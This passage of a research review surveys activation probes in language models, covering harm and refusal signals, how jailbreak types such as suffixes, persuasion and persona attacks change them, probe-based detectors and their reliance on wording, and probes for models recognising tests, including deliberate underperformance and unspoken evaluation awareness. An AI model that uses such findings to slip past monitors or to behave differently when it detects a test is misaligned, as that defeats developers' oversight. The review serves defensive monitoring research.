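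*SafeDepth* (2026) gives an example from a system that chooses which layers to run for each token. A probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, but changing a single decision about a later layer reversed whether the model refused. Such reversals were selective, as another 170 refusals stayed the same. They still show that a correct reading in the middle of the network does not guarantee how the model will reply.

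Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs of matched requests. Part of one request's activations was copied into the other to see how far the model's behaviour followed. Copying the component along a single harm direction changed refusals somewhat. Copying further directions for moral content changed the model's moral judgements more but had little additional effect on refusals. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside these directions. By this measure, the model does use its representation of harm, as the fourth condition requires, but that representation accounts for only a minority of the decision. The result comes from one model, and a less thorough comparison suggested that refusals in Llama-3.1-8B depend on moral content more broadly.

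The two signals also seem to arise at different stages of training. In OLMo-3, the directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The refusal direction mostly formed later, during chat training, and its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) likewise found that probes could detect harm with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.99 in five pretrained Mamba models, which have no attention.

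If refusal is a later addition, further training might remove it and leave the harm signal behind. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training models on 50 to 400 examples to comply with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores for those requests hardly changed. A detector that uses the harm signal could therefore keep working after training that removes refusal, at least if nobody trains the model specifically to fool the detector.

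### What jailbreaks do to the harm signal

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks work by hiding the harm from the model or by suppressing the refusal. This matters for monitors that read the model's activations, because they can detect a harmful request only if the activations still represent it as harmful.

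Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense at the end of a request, in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix shifted the attention of important heads from the request to itself, and the refusal signal fell to about the level for harmless prompts. They contrast this with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that such suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. The two findings are compatible if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

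Zhao and colleagues compared suffixes with two other kinds of jailbreak, persuasive rewording and elaborate role-play templates. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, sometimes made both scores negative.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak and seven models, with less reassuring results. They built their harmfulness direction more carefully than most, by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words. Effective jailbreaks lowered the activations' similarity to this direction in most of the models, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. Jailbreaks that used poems caused some of the largest reductions but worked on Vicuna 13B only a third of the time.

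For each type of jailbreak, they also computed the average change it makes to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Vicuna 13B, only 2% of these still succeeded, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. When they removed the harmfulness component from the vector before subtracting it, 48% succeeded. Much of what the jailbreaks have in common on that model therefore seems to involve harmfulness. On MPT 7B, 5% succeeded with the full vector and 7% with the harmfulness component removed, so harmfulness played almost no part there.

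Some of the disagreement may come from where each group measured. Ball and colleagues say they measured at the last token of the instruction, but Zhao and colleagues list an earlier version of that work among studies that measured at the end of the template. A lower reading at the end of the template might mean only that the model is about to answer. To address this problem, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt. They reached similar conclusions, though the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

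The two groups also measured different things. Ball and colleagues tested whether the harm signal was lower than it would have been without the jailbreak, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested whether the activation was closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. If positive scores are on the harmful side, a jailbreak that reduces a score from 0.3 to 0.1 has suppressed the signal by the first measure but left the prompt on the harmful side by the second.

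Differences between attacks probably explain most of what remains. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, while an attack that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both. An attack that rewrote the request suppressed the harm signal, much as persuasion did in Zhao and colleagues' study, but raised the refusal signal. All of these jailbreaks succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction determines whether the model refuses.

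Chua and colleagues then looked at activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harm signal returned strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks, and more weakly for the code attack. So a monitor that reads only the prompt will miss some attacks that it could catch if it also read activations as the model began writing the harmful text.

Fine-tuning the model so that the two signals rose together on harmful text cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so the coupling may not explain the whole reduction.

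### Detectors based on the harm signal

Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, averages the harm score s over all layers at the last token of the instruction and flags the prompt if the result is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages used in s, and it adds very little computation to running the model.

They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly on each chat model, with Latent Guard's figure first.

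| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 100.0 vs 100.0 | 91.0 vs 99.2 | 100.0 vs 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 vs 0.0 | 65.0 vs 6.8 | 75.0 vs 17.8 |
| Jailbreak templates | 100.0 vs 76.0 | 100.0 vs 50.0 | 53.5 vs 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 vs 84.4 | 78.5 vs 50.0 | 91.6 vs 50.0 |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 vs 45.5 | 59.3 vs 37.3 | 54.6 vs 59.4 |

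Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its lead was largest on persuasion prompts, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them. Those misses would be expected if persuasion sometimes hides the harm.

This is impressive for a detector built from 200 examples, but the test is weak evidence of how it would perform in use. The test includes only prompts that the chat model itself got wrong, so the table gives no false-positive rate for ordinary requests. Latent Guard also had an advantage because the examples behind its averages included prompts from Sorry-Bench and XSTest, the datasets that supplied the harmful-but-answered and harmless-but-refused test prompts. Zhao and colleagues report that it often did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on data from other sources.

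*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger collection of prompts called WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and harmless requests in both direct and adversarial forms, such as a fictional scenario. In the chat models' final layer, direct harmful prompts and direct harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and both were distinct from the adversarial prompts. But harmful and harmless adversarial prompts overlapped. A prompt's position therefore depended on its framing as well as its content, and adversarial framing blurred the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that a monitor needs.

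The overlap was measured in the activations at the last token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. Some of the overlap may therefore arise because the model tends to answer both kinds of adversarial prompt, regardless of how harmful it represents them to be.

Harmful and harmless prompts can still be separated despite the overlap. Saglam and colleagues trained a six-layer neural network on the same activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and it distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, including adversarial ones, with an AUC of 0.98. A network of that size can learn boundaries that no single direction could express, so this is better evidence that activations can be used to detect harmful prompts than that they can be used to steer the model. The network blocked nearly all direct harmful requests and few direct harmless ones, but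 it was more likely to block harmless prompts with an adversarial framing. Saglam and colleagues used only WildJailbreak for training and for most of the testing.

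## Whether probes read harm or wording

Latent Guard often did worse on prompts from unfamiliar sources, and so do many other probes. Researchers usually train a probe on one collection of harmful prompts and another of harmless ones, and the two collections differ in more than harm. For example, two widely used sets are AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, which contains ordinary ones. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while most Alpaca prompts do not. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, and so removes it before training any probe. Differences in vocabulary and sentence form are harder to remove.

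A probe that relied on such differences would fail the third condition, that the separation follows harm itself.

### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful prompts mostly detect wording rather than harm. They trained linear classifiers on the final-layer activations at the last token of seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training.

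They then trained probes on Alpaca plus one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. On Dolly, another set of ordinary requests, the 14 resulting probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of prompts as harmless. But they flagged only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Detection didn't improve with larger models. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and the one on the 70B model flagged 0.5%.

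These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, and each test set contains only one class, so part of the failure could be a shift in all the scores that a new threshold would fix. Wang and colleagues don't report AUCs for this test, but their accuracies put limits on them. One of the Gemma 3 27B probes flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. That 10% scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUC for the two sets was at most 0.90. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, which can't happen if every HarmBench prompt scores above every Dolly prompt.

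So the probes did get worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a new threshold would not have fully repaired them. The size of the drop is unclear, even for the probe that did best on HarmBench. It caught 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and flagged 16% of Dolly prompts, and those rates are consistent with any AUC from 0.26 to 0.89.

The choice of training data also made failure likely. The two harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe can therefore do well in training by treating questions as harmful, and then miss "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", which comes from AdvBench. This is the reverse of the earlier phishing example. Nothing in the training data discouraged this rule, but the probes can't have relied on it alone, because they classified most of Dolly as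 harmless and Dolly also contains plenty of questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood.

A different pair of training sets gave a very different result. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. Both sets consist mostly of instructions. The test set mixed new prompts from those two sources with HarmBench, the similar JailbreakBench, and the safe half of XSTest. The best method had an average AUC of 0.98 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

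This shows that probes can transfer to HarmBench, but the test was fairly easy. HarmBench resembles AdvBench in style. The safe XSTest prompts are mostly questions and were tested without their unsafe counterparts, so a probe that had only learned to recognise AdvBench-style commands would still have classified them correctly.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of wording directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful sets flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the harmless versions, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless.

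This is better evidence about wording than the transfer test, because the experiment changes one thing at a time. In most cases a prompt's form was enough to make the probe flag it, and changing the form was enough to prevent that. Some of the replacements are strange, though. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and was given "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". It isn't obvious how a model would represent a request like that.

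The experiment would have been more informative if it had included the harmful originals, paraphrased in the same way. If the probes still flagged them, harm would have been contributing as well as form; if not, the probes would have been responding to form alone. The paraphrased prompts that were tested may have passed only because they no longer looked like the harmful training set.

Alarming words also led to false positives. The false-positive rate was between 40% and 80% on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process.

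Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, and it classified 84% to 100% of prompts from the training datasets correctly, usually more than 95%. This shows that high accuracy on those datasets is not enough to tell a harm detector from a word counter. Their first-layer probes support the same point, since they were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data even though the model has done very little processing by that layer. The naive Bayes result is weaker evidence for their conclusion that probes rely on similar surface patterns, because two classifiers can give the same answers while using different information, and the comparison included no prompts from outside the training datasets.

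### The probe and the model

A model may represent harmfulness even if a probe trained on its internals relies on wording. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the probes fail to use what the models have learned.

That conclusion is probably right, but this test doesn't establish it. The four datasets are the ordinary ones, so high accuracy on them says little about the bread recipes or the Python processes, where the probes went wrong. And a model might work out whether a prompt is harmful only when something asks it to, in which case the information would be missing from the activations that the probe uses. Zhao and colleagues' harm scores, which needed no such question, are a better reason to think that the information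 is there. (Some researchers add a question about harm to the prompt before reading the activations, a method that belongs with other attempts to get a cleaner signal.)

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their main axes of variation. The harmless versions landed among the harmful originals, and they took this as a sign that the model's representations mostly reflect structure. But a plot like this can hide a distinction that a probe would easily find. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the main axis of variation among harmless prompts separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.67, while a direction fitted to the labels in the same activations reached 0.98. Harm may account for only a small part of the variation in activations between prompts.

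### When both classes use the same words

Researchers can check whether a probe detects more than wording by testing it on prompts whose words don't reveal the label and comparing it with a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos did both in October 2026, on four pretrained models with no chat training.

XSTest suits this purpose because its safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided it into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them. One group covers words with two meanings, as in killing a process and killing a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the probe couldn't learn during training which uses of the eighth group's words were safe.

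The text-only classifiers used the same folds as the probes. Short sequences of characters gave an AUC of 0.73, single words gave 0.68, and prompt length gave 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 and beat the best text-only classifier in every group and on every model, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average.

This is good evidence that the activations contain relevant information beyond the prompt's vocabulary. But the comparison is with a classifier that counts characters, which can't identify which noun "kill" applies to. Almost any representation of sentence meaning could. The result therefore rules out simple keyword matching but doesn't show that the probes detect harm specifically.

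Tsatsos then trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. He used 655 prompts that OR-Bench's moderation system had classified as toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but that it had classified as safe, and added 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the results, with flagging rates measured at each probe's default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of "unsafe".

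| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on XSTest (text only: 0.73) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AUC on OR-Bench (text only: 0.64) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Ordinary instructions flagged | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

The probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and on Llama-3.1-8B the margins of error overlap. About a third of the requests that only sound dangerous would have set off an alarm. That share depends on OR-Bench's labels, which come from its own moderation process, so some prompts labeled harmless may deserve a flag.

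When the same probes only have to distinguish the same toxic prompts from the Alpaca instructions, they reach an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998. A developer who used Alpaca as the harmless class, as many studies do, would conclude that all four probes were excellent.

The thresholds also transferred badly. Tsatsos set each one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the probes then caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Judging by the AUCs, the probes kept much of their ability to rank harmful prompts above safe ones, so in this case a new threshold would recover some of the loss.

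*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and describes probes as keyword counters. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. A probe that has lost its signal has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that the harmless prompt outscores the harmful one in more than nine pairs out of ten, so reversing the sign of every score would make the probe a good detector again, with an AUC above 0.90.

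The activations must therefore still have differed consistently between the two classes, but the probe ranked the classes backwards. A classifier that only counted the removed words would have dropped to 0.5. Perhaps the remaining words pushed the scores in the opposite direction, or perhaps the gaps left in the harmful prompts made the probe score them as unusually bland. Either way, the result confirms that the probe depended heavily on certain words, but it doesn't show whether the remaining difference reflected harm.

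Probes for a model's own behaviour can have the same weakness. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, also from ICML 2026, examined probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered their AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. Probes meant to detect safety tests have a similar problem because tests often have a recognisable format.

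### Holding out whole datasets

More varied training data should make shortcuts less useful. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email or a tool's output.

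Researchers usually test a probe on such a collection with cross-validation. They divide all the prompts at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out. Two similar datasets count as one, which leaves 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with the leave-one-dataset-out test, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four models from three families, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

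These AUCs pool the scores from all 17 probes, because most of the datasets contain only one class and have no AUC of their own. If one dataset's scores are all too low, the pooled AUC falls, even though an AUC within that dataset would not. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the datasets need different thresholds. The pooled AUC is arguably the right measure for a deployed detector, which has to use one threshold on everything.

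The results behind the average vary widely. Accuracy on one dataset of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when training excluded that dataset, while accuracy on SafeGuard, another dataset, fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Both contain malicious and harmless prompts, so datasets with only one class can't fully explain the drops. A developer also couldn't predict the failures from another model's results. When training excluded the dataset of prompt injections in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% of those injections on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

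One likely reason for the gap is that activations make it easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 89% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and 97% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so identifying the source often reveals the label.

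If the information about source were separate from the information about malice, removing the information about source should improve accuracy. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identified the source and removed them before training. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, as accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34 on the tool injections. Some directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to detect malicious prompts, so a developer can't remove them without losing some of the information about malice. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the datasets and training against a classifier that guesses the source, and none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

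Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 sparse-autoencoder features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information.

The probe again did poorly on HarmBench. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench when HarmBench was left out. The HarmBench result is better than that of any probe Wang and colleagues tested, but still poor for a detector trained on 16 other datasets. When the probe read the last token of the template instead of the end of the user's message, it caught 65% of HarmBench, but its detection rate on one set of email injections fell from 71% to 29%. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest this may be because activations at the end of the template reflect the coming refusal, and models refuse harmful requests more readily than they refuse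 to follow instructions in emails.

Fomin also left whole categories out of the training data. When AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out, the probe caught 45% of their prompts, compared with 71% when only one was left out at a time. So training on either dataset helps a probe detect prompts from the other, which makes Llorente-Saguer's success on HarmBench after training on AdvBench less surprising. The two studies also used different versions of HarmBench, since Fomin's included requests with added context.

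At its default threshold, Fomin's probe did worse than two text-only detectors. It caught 70% of harmful requests and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 97% and flagged 3.0%. Llama-3.1-8B itself, when asked whether a prompt was malicious, caught 86% and flagged 4.4%, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that the model can recognise harm that a probe misses.

The order reversed for instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The probe caught 67% of them, Llama Guard 27% and the model's own answers 7%. However, the model's answers depended on how the question was worded. In a smaller comparison, the model caught 93% of hidden instructions when prompted to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

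### High scores on familiar prompts

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It reports that probes using one direction in one layer robustly detect unsafe prompts in eight areas such as finance, law and cybersecurity, as well as toxic text and prompt injections. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.99 for finance and 0.98 for law. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and a perfect detector scores 1.

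"Robust" here means only that results varied little between random choices of training examples. For each area, a separate probe was trained on 500 examples from that area and tested on the area's remaining examples. The results show that the method is stable and that retraining takes little data, but they don't test whether a probe trained on finance would work on law. The probes also beat several published safety classifiers by a wide margin, but those classifiers had no such examples to learn from.

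They also trained probes on text encoders, smaller models that turn text into vectors and don't write replies, as a stronger baseline than word counts. The probe on BERT scored 0.96 for finance, close to the 0.99 on Llama, so that task needs little of what a chat model adds. For code, the scores were 0.75 on BERT and 0.96 on Llama, which suggests that the larger model's activations hold much more of the relevant information. Implicit hate speech was the hardest test, and no probe scored above 0.75 on it. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts.

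Ermellino and colleagues go on to claim that their direction plays a causal role in the model. They subtracted a multiple α of the probe's unit-length direction ŵ from the activations of unsafe prompts and counted how often the label changed from unsafe to safe. At moderate values of α, nearly all the labels changed, whereas a random direction had almost no effect. But the label came from the probe, not from the model's output, and the probe's new score follows from arithmetic:

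w·(x − αŵ) + b = (w·x + b) − α|w|.

A large enough α always makes the score negative. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where w has length one, an α of 2 would lower the score of "How can I kill a person?" from 1.7 to −0.3. Moving along a random direction hardly changes the score, because that direction is nearly at right angles to w. Any linear probe would give this result, even one trained on random labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

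Testing probes on familiar data remains common. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (September 2026) trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B for three datasets. F1 was 0.99 on the direct prompts in WildJailbreak, 0.83 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on AEGIS 2.0. Each test used prompts from the same dataset as the training, with no text-only classifier for comparison, so the scores don't show whether the probes detected harm or the habits of whoever compiled the dataset. They conclude that models store safety information in a linearly separable form, but their probe is a six-layer neural network like the one Saglam and colleagues used, so its scores can't show that the separation is linear.

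Scores like these are useful to a developer that has labelled prompts from its own service and whose users' prompts don't change much. Such a developer may care only about performance on familiar data. A shortcut that works on all of that traffic causes no problems until the traffic changes or someone tries to evade the detector.

### Reusing a probe on a newer model

The model can change, as can the prompts. Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model and then release further versions. Each round of training alters the activations, so an auditor's probe that works on one version may not work on the next.

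Tsatsos applied the four XSTest probes, without adjustment, to two successors of each pretrained model. These were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by training on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. Chat training had rotated the difference between the average safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 34°, and distillation by 31° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

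If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation d′, so a rotation of 35° still leaves 82% of it. A fresh probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.93. By the earlier formula, Φ(d′/√2), losing 18% of the separation would lower this to about 0.89, and the transferred probe reached 0.90. In all four distilled models, the transferred probes kept somewhat more separation than this calculation predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

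The rotation was not specific to safety either. Tsatsos computed 38 other directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. He also tried models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had barely moved, so he could not use them to test whether a probe survives a substantial change.

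The threshold was less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. Checking only the AUC would miss this increase, because AUC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold.

In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, a direction from the pretrained model kept its AUC to within 0.010 when applied to the chat model in three of four model families. The exception was Gemma 3, where chat training rotated the direction by 73° and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.92. That is still far above the 0.72 expected from the angle alone, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75% to 17.5%. A newly fitted direction could still recover the information from the chat model's activations, but the old one had become nearly useless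 for a detector that must keep false alarms rare.

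## Whether models represent being tested

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use. The prediction fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, so evaluators want to detect or suppress that recognition.

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that a prompt looks like a test, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have recognized the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking a model about testing may itself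 suggest a test, which a probe avoids by reading the activations without changing the prompt.

But because the label depends on context, a probe can only detect typical signs of a test. Some of these signs are formatting, such as four lettered answer options, and a probe for tests can rely on them much as a probe for harm can rely on wording.

### A probe made from questions about testing

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that represents being tested. The most successful training set had 203 entries with direct questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and the options "Yes" and "No". Each question appeared twice, once with each answer filled in. The direction was the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of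 answer. The letters A and B were balanced across them so that the label couldn't be inferred from the letter.

They tested the direction on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from tests and some from ordinary use. At layer 23, it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. The 0.816 is slightly inflated because they used the same dataset to choose the best of the model's 80 layers. The probe also did well on other collections, where the tests were mathematics and science benchmarks and the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca and WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations.

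Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception. It labelled 37% of one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the other three. They concluded that models may already represent such tests as artificial. But in two of the sets, the probe tended to score scripted conversations in which the assistant deceived someone as more test-like than honest ones. Both versions came from the same test, so the probe was responding to something besides whether the prompt was a test. It also mislabelled some real users' prompts as tests, including mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

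Their steering experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, of which the model normally answered 58.6% correctly. Accuracy fell to 15.6% when they told the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated and should get as many answers wrong as possible. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model it was now deployed recovered 83%.

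Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, only slightly more than random guessing would. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy, which counts as a recovery of 22%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore come from making the model's deliberately wrong answers more random, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may only have added noise. They suggest that the probe directions failed because the model doesn't use them to underperform. The prompt announced a test and told the model what to do, so the model had little need to recognise one.

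### Separating format from context

Benchmarks and ordinary conversations differ in format as well as purpose, so success at telling them apart doesn't show which difference a probe detects. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with four groups of prompts:

- **Tests in benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics.
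- **Casually worded tests:** opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.
- **Casual user prompts:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
- **User prompts in benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations, using only benchmark-format tests and casual user prompts matched for length. Devbunova also trained a paired probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

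| | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual | User prompts, casual | User prompts, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired probe | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but its average accuracy over all four groups was 51%, about chance. Formal wording didn't cause the drop, since the probe still labelled nearly all user prompts as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with their structure unchanged. Answers that DeepSeek-V3 had accidentally left in its rewrites didn't cause it either. Before Devbunova removed those answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewrites as tests.

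This undermines earlier evidence because a probe that detects only format would have passed the earlier tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe may still detect more than format, since they trained it on pairs that differed only in the answer, and Devbunova didn't test it. But they checked it mainly by comparing benchmarks with ordinary requests, and their controls for length and special characters wouldn't rule out that it detects the layout of multiple-choice questions.

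Despite this result, the model may still represent being tested. The standard probe could fit its training data using format alone, so its training did not require finding such a representation. The paired probe, trained on activations from the same model, found a direction that sorted all four groups almost correctly.

The paired probe could have succeeded by recognising ShareGPT's subject matter, because both groups of user prompts came from ShareGPT and neither group of tests did. The prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same sources as its training prompts, so the evaluation wouldn't expose this shortcut. A better check would be to leave whole sources out of training and evaluate the probe on those, as Fomin did for malicious prompts. The casually worded tests are also a rough substitute for real ones, as Devbunova acknowledges. An opening line from a dialogue needn't contain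 any sign that it belongs to a test.

In the nearest thing to such a check, neither probe labelled any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. The probes may have missed a representation of these prompts as tests, or the model may treat them as ordinary requests, since many are plain instructions that a malicious user could have typed. Either way, an evaluator couldn't use these probes to find out whether the model recognises two of the most common safety benchmarks.

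The model itself may rely on format too. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether Devbunova's prompts came from tests. The best model had an AUC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but fell to 0.508 on these prompts, because it also took user prompts in benchmark format for tests. That is a reasonable guess, since few people write their questions as multiple choice. A probe that makes the same mistake could accurately reflect what the model has inferred, even though its output doesn't match the label.

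Nayan and colleagues also found probes that still worked on reworded prompts. Rewording prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at recognising tests from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer but not its representation. But the rewrites kept each prompt's meaning, so a probe that detected typical benchmark topics would also have worked on them.

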